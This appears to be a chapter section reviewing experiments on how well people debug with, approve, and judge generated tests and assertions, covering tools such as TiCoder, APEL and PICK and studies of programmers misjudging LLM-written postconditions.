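The results look better for generated tests when people already know that the code is faulty. In *Do Automatically Generated Test Cases Make Debugging Easier?*, Ceccato, Marchetto and colleagues (2015) ran three experiments with 55 people, from undergraduates to professors. The participants had to fix four faults in each of two existing Java programs, one that splits text into meaningful pieces and one that handles digital signatures.

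In the first experiment, 29 students worked with handwritten tests or with tests from Randoop, a generator that calls a program's functions in random order with random values. In the second, 15 researchers worked with handwritten tests or with tests from EvoSuite. In the third, 11 students worked only with handwritten tests, some of which had their original names replaced with meaningless ones. Generated tests are full of names like x0 and x1, and this experiment was designed to separate the effect of such names from that of the tests' simpler structure.

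Ceccato and colleagues conclude that generated tests were as useful for debugging as handwritten ones. For less experienced developers, generated tests were more useful on average, which the researchers attribute to the tests being less complex. A generated test may do something pointless, but it has fewer steps to follow than a handwritten test, which often takes a realistic scenario through several parts of a program, all of which the reader has to understand.

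This is consistent with the EvoSuite experiments because the tasks require people to find out different things. Someone testing `can_vote` has to question the expected result, while someone who knows that the function is faulty can use a test to see which lines run and what values they produce. Developers who receive code from an assistant usually have to question the expected result too, since nobody has told them whether the code has a fault.

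Better explanations might make it easier to question an expected result. In the first experiment, seven EvoSuite users suggested adding a short comment to each test saying what it does, which was the most frequent suggestion. In *The Impact of Test Case Summaries on Bug Fixing Performance*, Panichella and colleagues (2016) studied a tool that does something similar by writing a plain-language summary of the code each generated test runs. Participants looking for bugs to fix found about twice as many when the tests came with summaries.

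Both groups in that comparison had generated tests, so the result shows that understandable tests are better than obscure ones, but it doesn't show whether having tests is better than having none. It also suggests that some of the trouble in the EvoSuite experiments came from tests that were hard to read. Language models usually write tests with descriptive names and realistic values, which should make them easier to read. But a clear description can make a wrong expectation look deliberate. If someone had named the `can_vote` test "eighteen-year-olds cannot vote yet", some readers would spot the mistake at once, but others might think the name confirmed the rule.

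### Reviewers who read the tests first

*Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) studied whether it matters if reviewers read the tests or the code first. In the experiment, 93 developers performed more than 150 reviews. Some read the changed tests before the production code, which is the code that the finished software runs.

Reviewers who started with the tests found the same proportion of the defects in the production code as the other reviewers. They found more of the defects in the tests, but fewer maintainability issues in the production code, which are problems that make code harder to read or change without making it wrong. A simple explanation is that reviewers have limited attention and give more of it to what they read first.

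When tests come bundled with the code, finding more defects in the tests could be worth missing a few maintainability issues. A reviewer who objects to the False in the `can_vote` test has, in effect, also found the fault in the function. However, in the survey and interviews that accompanied the experiment, most developers preferred to review production code first because they considered it more critical and thought the tests should follow from it.

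The experiment found no sign that reading tests first makes people more lenient towards the production code. But it varied the order in which reviewers read the tests, so it can't show how many defects they would have missed with no tests at all. It also studied people reading tests, which requires them to think about what the program should do. Seeing only a message that all the tests passed may not require this. An assistant that asks people to approve tests before it shows any code extends the idea of reading tests first.

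### Students working with tests from language models

A language model can base a test's expected result on the task description, so it doesn't have to copy a fault from the code as EvoSuite does. It can also get the expected result wrong when the code is right. Experiments with language-model tools have mostly studied students learning to write tests.

The most recent study, *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues, October 2026), compared two kinds of help for 18 students with less than a year's experience of unit testing. Ten used a general assistant of their choice, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which could write the tests for them. Eight used TestCompass, which points out untested behaviour and describes what to do and what should happen, but leaves the student to write the test.

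All participants wrote tests for two finished Java programs, one that steers a rover across a grid and one that keeps score in bowling. They received a list of requirements for each program and had to test it as thoroughly as possible, but nobody asked them to decide whether it was correct. The researchers recorded their screens and later measured how many planted faults each set of tests could detect.

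| | Rover: TestCompass / general AI | Bowling: TestCompass / general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes writing, revising or reading tests | 22.3 / 11.1 | 27.1 / 8.9 |
| Minutes consulting the tool | 2.3 / 13.5 | 2.5 / 12.4 |
| Minutes reading the program's code | 1.3 / 1.8 | 2.7 / 0.8 |
| Number of tests | 12.0 / 28.3 | 17.9 / 27.6 |
| Tests with errors | 0.0% / 0.3% | 11.0% / 2.6% |
| Planted faults detected | 79.2% / 84.9% | 80.8% / 91.5% |

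Students with a general assistant produced more tests and spent much less time on them. Their tests detected slightly more planted faults on average, but neither difference in detection was statistically significant. With groups this small, the study could detect only a large effect. The groups were also not fully random, because one student assigned to TestCompass used a general assistant instead, and the researchers counted that student in the general-assistant group.

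The recordings show that seven of the eight TestCompass users ran their tests or looked at the results in each task. Only five of the ten general-assistant users did so on the rover task, and six on the bowling task. The others handed in tests without having seen whether they passed. But the general-assistant group averaged slightly more time running tests on the rover task, 3.7 minutes compared with 2.9 for the TestCompass group. If only half of the general-assistant group accounts for that time, those students averaged over seven minutes, more than the average TestCompass user. Access to generated tests therefore didn't make everyone less careful.

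Skipping the check did the students little harm, because nearly all of the generated tests were right. It may do more harm if the program is faulty, because a test with a correct expected result would fail, but only someone who ran it would see the failure. The experiment can't show how often students would have missed a fault this way, because the programs they received were meant to be correct.

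TestCompass would have a different weakness with a faulty program, because it bases its advice on the program's code, the existing tests and a record of which lines those tests run. The language model then reviews its advice against the same material. If the code contained the mistake in `can_vote`, the tool could tell a student to check that an 18-year-old gets False. The student might trust the test more for having written it, but the expected result would have come from the faulty code, as it does with EvoSuite.

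Students gave general assistants an average of 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness and TestCompass 3.3, but their confidence hardly changed in either group. They were asked how confident they were in writing thorough tests, not how confident they were that the programs they had tested were correct, so we can't tell from their ratings whether generated tests make people overconfident.

Fang and colleagues adapted both tasks from an earlier experiment that compared ChatGPT, a testing checklist and both together. Students performed about equally well in all three conditions, and the study also raised the concern that students did little to verify ChatGPT's answers. In both experiments, the people who skipped checks were beginners doing a voluntary exercise. Professional developers who are responsible for the code may behave differently.

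## Approving tests before seeing the code

In the experiments on generated tests, people received tests for code that already existed. Fakhoury and colleagues built TiCoder, a tool that asks people about tests before showing them code. In its user study, people who used it picked the right program about twice as often as people who saw only code. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from better checking, because their answers about the tests also shortened the list of programs they had to check.

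### How TiCoder chooses its questions

The user describes a function in ordinary language. TiCoder then works in a loop:

1. A language model generates a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each with an input and an expected output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program and records which programs pass.
3. It picks the test that best separates the programs and shows it to the user.
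4. The user answers that the test should pass, that it should fail, or that the result is undefined because the function was never meant to handle that input.
5. TiCoder discards every program that contradicts the answer and returns to step 3 with the rest.

After a set number of questions, the user sees the remaining programs and the tests they approved. In another version of TiCoder, a user who rejects a test also supplies the correct output. This makes no difference for a function that returns only True or False, since rejecting one answer implies the other. For a function that returns a number, rejecting an output of 3 rules out only the programs that return 3, but adding that the correct output is 0 rules out every program that doesn't return 0.

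To choose a test, TiCoder counts how many of the remaining programs pass it and how many fail it. The test's score is

score = min(passing, failing) / max(passing, failing)

The score is 1 if the test splits the programs in half and 0 if they all behave the same way. When the score is high, either answer will remove many programs. Fakhoury and colleagues illustrate this with three candidates for the lowercase-and-underscore exercise. Program 1 wrongly allows the string to start with a capital letter, Program 2 wrongly allows more than two sequences of letters, and Program 3 is correct.

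| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (wrong expected output) | passes | fails | fails | 1/2 |
| Test 2 (wrong expected output) | passes | passes | fails | 1/2 |
| Test 3 (right expected output) | passes | passes | passes | 0/3 = 0 |

The only correct test has the lowest score, because approving it would remove no programs. A wrong test can be a good one to ask the user about, as long as the user notices that it is wrong. Tests 1 and 2 have the same score, but rejecting Test 1 removes only Program 1, while rejecting Test 2 removes both faulty programs. The score can't reflect this difference because TiCoder calculates it before the right answer is known.

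The user's answers also affect the order of the programs. TiCoder ranks the remaining programs by how many of the generated tests they pass. Before the user answers, Program 1 ranks first because it passes all three tests, two of which are wrong.

The score ignores programs that crash on a test, which can waste a question. In another exercise, the highest-scoring test called the function with an empty list. Eight of the 80 programs passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, which gives a score of 8/11, or 0.73. But the reference solution also crashes on an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined", which removes no programs.

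### The user study

Fifteen people from Microsoft and universities took part, eleven of whom had more than five years' experience with Python. Each did three tasks, using a different assistant for each, in a Latin square design that spread the assistants evenly over people and tasks. One assistant showed only code, one had participants mark tests as pass or fail before seeing code, and one hid the expected outputs and had participants supply them.

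LOWERUNDERSCORE was the lowercase-and-underscore exercise. In FIRSTMISSING, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. In MAXPRODUCT, it had to find the largest product of neighbouring numbers that form an increasing run. For each task, the researchers prepared five programs, one right and four wrong. Participants had up to 15 minutes to say whether any was right and, if so, which one. They could copy the code into an editor and run it, but they couldn't change it.

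The assistants that used tests asked users about two tests per task. The researchers chose tests that together removed one or two of the wrong programs, so someone who answered correctly saw three or four programs instead of five.

| | Code alone | Mark tests pass or fail | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Average time, in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
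| Programs shown after correct test answers | 5 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |

The improvement over code alone was statistically significant when participants marked tests (p = 0.001) but not when they supplied the output. Time did not differ significantly, so the extra questions didn't slow people down noticeably.

Participants also rated their cognitive load, or how demanding the work felt, on a standard questionnaire. The total was significantly lower with either kind of test question. People who marked tests reported less mental demand, effort and stress, and people who supplied outputs reported less mental demand and effort and a more comfortable pace. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest this was because there was less code to read and the tests gave people something concrete to reason about. One participant who saw only code had trouble asking what an "increasing contiguous subsequence" was until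 they made up an example with the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 1, whereas participants with tests could use the examples on the screen.

The questionnaire also asked participants how confident they were in their answers. Neither kind of test question changed their confidence significantly, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest rise. The ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't show whether anyone was well calibrated.

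Participants given only the code failed in ways also seen in other studies of checking without tests. On LOWERUNDERSCORE, three people chose a wrong program. One ran none of the code, and the other two wrote tests but didn't find an input that exposed the fault. On MAXPRODUCT, the two who failed had tested only the programs that looked right to them. One unusually thorough participant worked through every program by hand, ran tests to confirm each suspicion and got all three tasks right. But in general, people who took longer were no more accurate.

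### How much of the gain is better checking

If all 15 participants had used each assistant once, every reported share would be a multiple of 1/15, but 0.84 and 0.64 are not. The shares look like ordinary averages over groups of unequal size, though they could be estimates from the researchers' mixed-effects regression, which allows for differences between people and between tasks. Six correct answers out of 15 is 0.40, 11 out of 13 is 0.846 and 11 out of 17 is 0.647, which match the reported shares if the extra digits are dropped instead of rounded. The same group sizes fit the reported times, since 3,694 seconds over 13 tasks is 284.15 per task and 4,316 seconds over 17 is 253.88. The groups also add up to 45, the total number of tasks.

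If this is right, at least two participants never marked tests as pass or fail, and the assistants were not evenly spread. An exact test on 6 out of 15 and 11 out of 13 still gives a p-value of about 0.02, although it ignores that many of the same people are in both groups. That is weaker evidence than the reported 0.001, but it supports the same conclusion.

A shorter list makes the task easier even for someone who learns nothing from the tests. Suppose a quarter of participants can identify the right program and the others guess. With five programs, 40% would be right, as in the group that saw only code. With four programs, 44% would be right, and with three, 50%. Guessing from a shorter list would explain only a small part of the increase from 40% to 84%.

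But people who don't know the answer rarely guess at random. They choose the program that looks best, so removing one tempting program could help them more than this calculation suggests. On LOWERUNDERSCORE, that extra help would have been limited. The three people who failed with code alone each chose a different wrong program, and the tests removed at most two wrong programs, so at least one of those three choices would have remained on the shortened list.

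The study needed two more groups to separate the effect of the tests from the effect of the shortened list. One would see the shortened list without tests, and the other would see the tests and all five programs. Comparing people who saw only the shortened list with those who approved tests would show whether the tests helped people judge the programs that passed.

Other choices in the design favoured TiCoder. The researchers selected exercises for which the language model could write tests that caught various kinds of error, and there was always a correct program to find. They rewrote the ambiguous description of the lowercase-and-underscore exercise to specify two sequences of letters. This left little to clarify in that task, although TiCoder is mainly meant for finding out what users mean when their request is unclear.

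### A correct answer that half the people missed

One question in FIRSTMISSING used the list [1, 2, 4, 6]. The correct output is 0, the smallest number missing from the list. Everyone who saw a test with 0 as the expected output approved it. But when people had to supply the output themselves, half answered 0 and half answered 3. Those who answered 3 had probably started counting from the first number in the list.

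The 0 on the screen may have reminded people that the description said to start from 0, or they may have accepted it because it was there and looked reasonable. Either way, everyone would be expected to approve the correct test, so the result can't distinguish the two explanations. To do that, the researchers would have had to show some participants the same test with 3 as the expected output.

Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might not have caught a test that wrongly expected 3. Anyone who would have given 3 as the answer unprompted would presumably have approved the test, and a few others might have approved it too. All participants did reject a LOWERUNDERSCORE test that expected True for "Hello_world". But a capital letter and a missing underscore rule are easier to check than an edge case that the reader has misunderstood, and how often people misjudge generated assertions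 depends a good deal on the assertion.

A mistake at this stage is serious because TiCoder removes every program that contradicts the user's answer. Every correct program returns 0 for this list, so if a user approves 3, TiCoder removes all of them and shows the user only wrong programs. Any program that returns 3 passes the test the user approved, so the code and the test both reflect the user's misreading.

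If 13 people marked tests and 17 supplied outputs, wrong outputs could account for the whole difference between the two groups. One person supplied a wrong output on LOWERUNDERSCORE, and half of the group did on FIRSTMISSING, which would be three people if that group had six. That leaves 13 who answered the tests correctly. Two of them chose a wrong program on MAXPRODUCT, so 11 of the 13 succeeded, the same as in the group that marked tests.

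The risk grows with the number of questions. If a person answers each question correctly 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the correct programs remain after five questions only 77% of the time. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users must be able to skip a test when they are unsure. When they simulated users who always supplied the right output, five questions raised the share of exercises with a correct top-ranked program by 16 to 54 percentage points, depending on the language model and the exercise set. They treat these gains as an upper bound for real users.

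### Allowing for wrong answers

A method can also keep a candidate program after an answer that counts against it. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) does this for SQL, a language for retrieving information from databases. Its system, APEL, uses the language model Codex to generate candidate programs for a request. It then builds a small database on which the programs give different results and asks a person which result is right.

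One request was to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty program listed the first names of cat owners and those of dog owners, then returned the names on both lists. Even an expert could easily miss this error in the code. But on a database in which Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, the program wrongly returns Alice, and people can see the mistake without knowing SQL.

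APEL gives each program a probability, starting from how often Codex produced it, and updates it after each answer:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance of this answer if the program were right

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so APEL rescales the results to add up to 1. The researchers initially assumed that people knew the right answer 70% of the time and otherwise picked an option at random. Suppose there are two equally likely programs, one of them right, and each question offers their two different outputs and "none of the above". A person then picks the right program's output with probability 0.7 + 0.3/3, or 0.8, and the wrong program's output with probability 0.1. Each correct answer therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the right program by 8, and each choice of the wrong program's output divides them by 8. After one such mistake and two correct answers, the odds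 for the right program are 8 to 1, a probability of 89%, whereas TiCoder would have discarded it after the mistake.

Eleven university students who had never used SQL and were not studying computer science answered questions about 240 requests. On average, 2.5 people worked on each request, and each answered 1.84 questions about it. The databases averaged about eight records, small enough to check by eye. The students picked the right output 72% of the time. With answers that accurate, TiCoder's rule would have eliminated the right program almost half the time after two independent questions.

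The table shows the share of requests for which each method arrived at a correct program. "Best possible" is the share for which at least one candidate was correct.

| Difficulty of request | Codex's first choice | APEL with students' answers | Original expert programs | Best possible for APEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
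| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

People who couldn't read the programs helped choose better ones, especially for hard requests. The experts' score needs some caution because two of the researchers used APEL themselves to decide which programs were correct, so their answers may favour the kinds of distinction that APEL brings out. They changed 61 of the 240 original answers. They kept the original whenever a request was ambiguous, and the corresponding author of the original collection endorsed the corrections.

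This study also doesn't show whether approving examples makes people better at checking code, because it compared the students with Codex working alone and had no group that read the programs. It does show that a method can get useful information from answers that are wrong more than a quarter of the time, provided it doesn't treat any of them as final.

APEL's question format might also help with cases like FIRSTMISSING, because it shows up to six possible outputs in random order, along with "none of the above". Someone who saw both 0 and 3 would have a reason to reread the description, and neither answer would look like the assistant's recommendation. But the options come from the candidate programs, so if those are all based on the same misreading, the list won't include the right output.

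Some difficulties remained no matter how the questions were asked. A few questions required people to add large numbers, and others were ambiguous, such as how many friends Kyle has when the database contains two students called Kyle. Some students found the work boring and wouldn't want to do it again. A programmer who needs the result may be more patient, but probably not enough to answer many questions about every function.

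### Voting on examples

PICK, a tool from 2026, takes a simpler approach to mistakes. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues applied it to three specialised languages: regular expressions, which describe patterns in text; access-control policies, which state who may do what; and linear temporal logic, which describes how a system should behave over time.

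PICK starts with about four candidates and shows the user two examples at a time, such as two strings that a regular expression might match. The user accepts or rejects each one, or marks it as unsure. If the user accepts a string, candidates that match it get a vote in favour and the others get a vote against. If the user rejects a string, candidates that match it get a vote against and the others get no vote. PICK removes a candidate after two votes against it, and selects the last one left only if it has at least one vote in favour.

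In early trials, a single vote against a candidate removed it, and many participants eliminated every candidate. This happened noticeably less often after Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold to two votes. The change is further evidence that real users make the mistakes that TiCoder's rule doesn't allow for.

The higher threshold requires more answers from the user. In an example about Unix file paths, the user accepts "/a/a" and "../a/", which leaves one candidate without a vote against it. A threshold of one would end the process there, but with a threshold of two, the user has to judge another pair of strings before PICK selects the same candidate. The threshold of two also protects against mistakes: if the user had wrongly rejected "/a/a", the right candidate would have remained.

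In controlled user studies, people were significantly more accurate with regular expressions and access-control policies when they used PICK than when they were shown the candidates directly. With linear temporal logic, PICK enabled novices to match people trained in the language. PICK can also end with no candidates left, which warns the user that none fits or that their own answers are inconsistent. Participants in the TiCoder study could say that no program was right, but a right program was always available at the start, so the study provides little evidence of how well people recognise that none is right.

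These languages are easier to handle than Python. Software can determine whether two regular expressions ever behave differently and, if so, produce a string that shows the difference. No general method can do this for two Python functions, so TiCoder depends on the language model happening to write a test that distinguishes them. If every generated test misses a fault, the user never sees a question about it.

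*Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (Rosa, Moreno-Lumbreras and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of CURRANTE, a similar tool for general-purpose code. Participants will write or edit a specification and have a language model generate tests from it. They will then ask for explanations, regenerate tests or delete them before the model writes the function. The tool will record when people look at the code, which could show whether they still read it after approving the tests.

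The plan has no group that works without tests, so it can't show whether reviewing tests improves the result. It also defines success as passing every test in the final suite, which the participant could change. So a participant who deletes the only test that exposes a fault would count as successful. To detect this, Rosa and colleagues would also need to run the finished functions on reference tests that participants can't change.

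## Judging whether a generated assertion is right

TiCoder and similar tools depend on people noticing when an expected result is wrong, but nobody in the TiCoder study saw the FIRSTMISSING question with a wrong answer. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed programmers right and wrong assertions for the same functions. The programmers recognised about three-quarters of the right assertions but caught only half of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

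### A wrong assertion that most people accepted

The assertions in this experiment were postconditions, which are claims about a function's output that should hold for every valid input, not just for the single input of a typical unit test. One of the functions, `common`, takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. Here are its two postconditions, with clearer variable names:

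```python
# right
assert (all(x in first and x in second for x in result)
        and result == sorted(set(result)))

# wrong
assert result == sorted([x for x in first
                         if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The right assertion checks that every element of the result is in both lists, and that the result is sorted and has no repeats. "Right" means only that the assertion never rejects a correct result. It can still miss faults. For example, a function that always returned an empty list would pass this one.

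The wrong assertion builds its own version of the answer and compares it with the result. If `first` is [1, 1, 2] and `second` is [1, 4], a correct function returns [1]. The assertion keeps each element of `first` that is in `second` and appears exactly once in the result. Both 1s meet these conditions, so it builds [1, 1]. This doesn't equal [1], so the assertion raises an error even though the function is correct. The condition `result.count(x) == 1` counts occurrences in the result, which has no repeats, so it doesn't filter out the second 1, although it looks as if it would.

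Of the people who saw the right version of the assertion, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the wrong version caught it. These percentages fit 12 people out of 13 and one out of 10. The function's description included two worked examples, but neither has a repeated number in the first list, so checking the wrong assertion against them would not have revealed the error.

Another function, `has_close_elements`, returns True if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Kaufman and Murali describe a generated assertion for it that skips every pair of equal numbers, when it should only avoid comparing a number with itself, so it fails on a list such as [2.0, 2.0]. In the experiment, 18% of people caught the wrong assertion for this function.

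### Right and wrong assertions compared

The 86 participants were Python programmers, and two-thirds of them were professional developers. The researchers used 26 functions from HumanEval, a public collection of programming exercises, and paired each with one right and one wrong postcondition. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, had written the postconditions for research that Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) describe in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*

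Each participant received ten function-and-assertion pairs, balanced between right and wrong assertions. Some came with a comment explaining the assertion. Participants had to assume the function was correct and decide whether the assertion accurately described its behaviour. They also rated how completely it did so, and gave their confidence on a scale from 0 to 5.

| | Right assertions | Wrong assertions |
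|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Average time when judged correctly | 103.4 seconds | 123.0 seconds |
| Average time when misjudged | 108.4 seconds | 97.1 seconds |

The difference in accuracy was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 in all four combinations of right or wrong assertion and right or wrong judgement, so it was not a useful sign that a judgement was mistaken.

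People took about 26 seconds longer to catch a wrong assertion than to accept one. This could mean that people find more faults when they read carefully, or that they spend extra time confirming a fault once they suspect it.

People judged wrong assertions less accurately than right ones, though not for every function. For `match_parens`, 82% of people caught the wrong assertion, but only 18% accepted the right one. Wrong assertions were slightly more complex on average, but this didn't explain the difference in accuracy.

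Participants were somewhat better at judging completeness, which Endres and colleagues had measured as the share of faulty programs that a correct assertion rejects. The faulty programs were a varied set of wrong solutions written by a language model. Participants' ratings rose with this measure, but the correlation was only 0.18. This supports Kaufman and Murali's conclusion that developers can tell stronger assertions from weaker ones on average, but it is too weak to make any single rating reliable.

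### What an approval is worth

At first sight, catching 49% of wrong assertions looks no better than tossing a coin. But someone tossing a coin would also reject half of the right assertions, and participants rejected only 26.1%. With H = 0.490 and F = 0.261, the signal-detection formulas from earlier give:

d' = −0.03 − (−0.64) ≈ 0.6

c = −(−0.03 − 0.64) / 2 ≈ 0.3

The sensitivity of 0.6 is low, about half that of Ben, the more sensitive of the two imaginary checkers introduced earlier. The positive criterion means that people leaned towards accepting. Someone with the same sensitivity but no lean either way would catch 62% of the wrong assertions and reject 38% of the right ones, with almost the same overall accuracy. Telling people to be more suspicious could therefore reduce misses, but it would also increase false rejections. These figures come from rates pooled over people and functions,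 which can make sensitivity look lower than it is for a typical person on a typical function.

The value of an approval also depends on how many of the generated assertions were right. Suppose 80 out of 100 are right, and a reader accepts right and wrong assertions at the rates found in the experiment. The reader accepts about 59 of the 80 right ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so about 85% of the accepted assertions are right, compared with 80% of the original 100.

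The reader also rejects 31 assertions, 21 of which are right. The reader judges 69 of the 100 correctly, while someone who accepted everything without reading would get 80. Reading may still be worthwhile, because accepting a wrong assertion can do more damage than rejecting a right one. If 95% of the assertions were right to begin with, the share among those the reader accepted would be only slightly higher, at about 96.5%.

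These calculations assume that people would judge a mostly correct set of assertions the same way as the evenly mixed set in the experiment. But they would probably accept more of both the correct and incorrect assertions once they noticed that most were correct.

Endres and colleagues report that GPT-4 produced correct postconditions for up to 96% of the exercises. That is the share of exercises, not of assertions, so it can't replace the 80% in the example.

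### Explanations that don't help

Kaufman and Murali originally set out to study whether comments help people judge assertions. Each assertion appeared with no comment or with one of four kinds, all written by language models:

- An exact comment described the assertion accurately.
- An over-specified comment added a requirement that the assertion didn't check.
- An under-specified comment left out a requirement that it did check.
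- An incorrect comment did both.

The under-specified comment for the correct assertion about `common` included the requirements that the elements be in both lists and in order, but left out the requirement that the result contain no repeats.

Comments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, and neither did exact comments on their own. People took longer with a comment, averaging 105 to 115 seconds compared with 94 without one. The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, though. The researchers analysed 719 judgements, or about 144 for each of the five conditions if evenly spread, and samples of that size would miss an improvement of ten percentage points more often than not.

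People were less accurate with under-specified comments than with exact ones, with 0.58 times the odds of a correct judgement (p = 0.037). Under-specified comments also raised average confidence from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25 (p = 0.005). Accuracy was 54.3% with under-specified comments and 62.7% with none, but the researchers treat that difference as anecdotal. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the evidence that under-specified comments reduce accuracy is fairly weak, though the evidence that they raise confidence is stronger.

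One possible reason, which the experiment didn't test, is that people judge the comment instead of the code. A comment that leaves out a requirement can be true even when the assertion is wrong. For example, a comment saying that `common` returns the sorted elements found in both lists would sound right next to either assertion.

In the study by Panichella and colleagues, the summaries that helped people fix bugs made obscure tests easier to follow. Kaufman and Murali's participants already had a description of the function and only one assertion to read. They needed to find an input that would break the assertion, and none of the comments included one.

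### How people reached their judgements

In a follow-up study, ten other programmers explained their reasoning aloud while judging assertions for five of the functions, including `common`. Every assertion had an exact comment. Kaufman and Murali identified five strategies in the 50 responses:

- comparing each part of the assertion with the matching requirement of the function
- following the assertion's logic step by step
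- trying an example that satisfies the assertion
- trying an example that breaks it
- relying on intuition

Comparing parts worked well when the parts of the assertion corresponded to the requirements. `any_int` checks whether three numbers are all integers and one is the sum of the other two. One participant noticed at once that the wrong assertion had no check for integers. The fault in `common` is harder to find this way, because the assertion has a part for every requirement but the part that handles repeats doesn't work.

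People judged the assertion to be wrong in 29 responses, and in 18 of these they tried an example that breaks it. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. This could explain some of the extra time people in the main experiment took to catch wrong assertions. It also suggests that people may never seriously try to break an assertion that looks right at first.

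Seven of the 12 responses that involved intuition were wrong, compared with only four of the other 38. But people may turn to intuition when an assertion is too hard to work out, in which case the difficulty would explain both the intuition and the mistakes.

In the think-aloud sessions, each participant saw three wrong assertions and two right ones, so 30 of the 50 were wrong. Participants judged 29 to be wrong and made 11 mistakes in total, so they must have missed six wrong assertions and rejected five right ones. They caught 80% of the wrong assertions and accepted 75% of the right ones, compared with averages of 49% and 66% for the same five functions in the main experiment.

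Explaining their reasoning to a researcher may have made people check more thoroughly. If so, asking programmers to give a reason for each approval could help more than giving them an explanation to read. But the think-aloud group had only ten members, nine of them had more than five years' programming experience, and all ten had exact comments, so the improvement may have other causes.

### The same lean in older studies

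People tended to accept wrong assertions even before language models wrote them. In *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012) asked 30 students in South Korea to judge invariants, properties that a program is supposed to preserve. The invariants came from Daikon, a tool that records a program's runs and reports whatever was true every time. Some were wrong because the runs didn't include a case where they fail.

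Each student had 35 or 60 minutes to judge, on paper, 84 to 127 invariants for one of three Java classes. Like Kaufman and Murali's participants, they had to assume the program was correct. Depending on the class and the university, students misjudged an average of 9.1% to 31.7% of the right invariants and 26.1% to 58.6% of the wrong ones. The table gives d' and c calculated from these averages, alongside Kaufman and Murali's results.

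| Study and material | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones caught | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staats, graduates, stack | 90.9% | 55.5% | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Staats, graduates, matrix | 75.9% | 73.9% | 1.34 | 0.03 |
| Staats, graduates, polynomial | 71.4% | 46.1% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Staats, undergraduates, stack | 74.5% | 41.4% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Staats, undergraduates, matrix | 69.0% | 60.1% | 0.75 | 0.12 |
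| Staats, undergraduates, polynomial | 68.3% | 54.7% | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Kaufman and Murali | 73.9% | 49.0% | 0.62 | 0.33 |

Each row for Staats and colleagues covers only three to seven students, so the differences between classes are unreliable. But the criterion is positive in every row, and students at both universities were significantly better at judging right invariants than wrong ones. Students had reason to lean somewhat towards accepting, because 65% to 83% of the invariants were right. This range also makes 80% a realistic figure for the earlier calculation, at least for this kind of tool.

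The invariants that nearly everyone misjudged tended to involve unusual cases. One was that reading the top of a stack returns null exactly when the stack is empty. This is false because the class also lets a programmer put null on the stack, so reading the top can return null when the stack isn't empty. As with the repeated numbers in `common`, the assertion matches what people expect the program to do, and they notice the error only if they think of an unusual input.

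Kaufman and Murali suggest two possible reasons why people lean towards judging assertions right. People may be biased towards accepting what an AI produces, or it may be harder to show that a statement is wrong than to confirm that it is right. The older results with Daikon favour the second explanation, because Daikon isn't the sort of AI assistant that people now use every day.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found the same tendency in a different task. They asked 62 people whether a set of formal rules would guarantee that a team won a simplified game of capture the flag. People were more often right than wrong when the rules guaranteed a win, but more often wrong when the rules allowed a loss. The researchers suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, without considering every plan the rules allowed. Translating the rules into English didn't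 significantly improve accuracy, although people preferred the English version. Average confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

### Whether experience helps

Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that general experience, skill in Python, practice at writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. Staats and colleagues also found no strong link between accuracy and experience or grades.

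Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement*, found that professional developers judged assertions more accurately than students did. Six professionals and 33 master's students assessed assertions about the same three Java classes that Staats and colleagues had used. Participants had to say whether each assertion could reject correct behaviour, could miss a fault, or did neither, and they could also answer "I don't know". The professionals were right 47% of the time and the students 25%, with 29% of all answers right.

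The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the test treated each person's six judgements as independent. There were only six professionals, so one or two unusually good ones could account for much of the gap. The task was also harder than Kaufman and Murali's, because participants had to look for two kinds of problem. On assertions that reject correct behaviour, 54% of answers implied that no such problem existed, close to the 51% of wrong assertions that Kaufman and Murali's participants accepted.

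The professionals never described one of these assertions as free of problems, whereas students did so 30% of the time. Experience may make people more cautious even when they can't identify the exact fault. Siu and colleagues, however, found that people who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind the rules in their task, tended to score somewhat higher but were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

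### When the code may be wrong too

Kaufman and Murali registered their predictions about comments in advance, but they examined the difference between right and wrong assertions only after they saw in an early look at the data that it was large. Unplanned findings like this often shrink when someone repeats the study, but similar results from Staats and from Siu make it unlikely that this one was a fluke.

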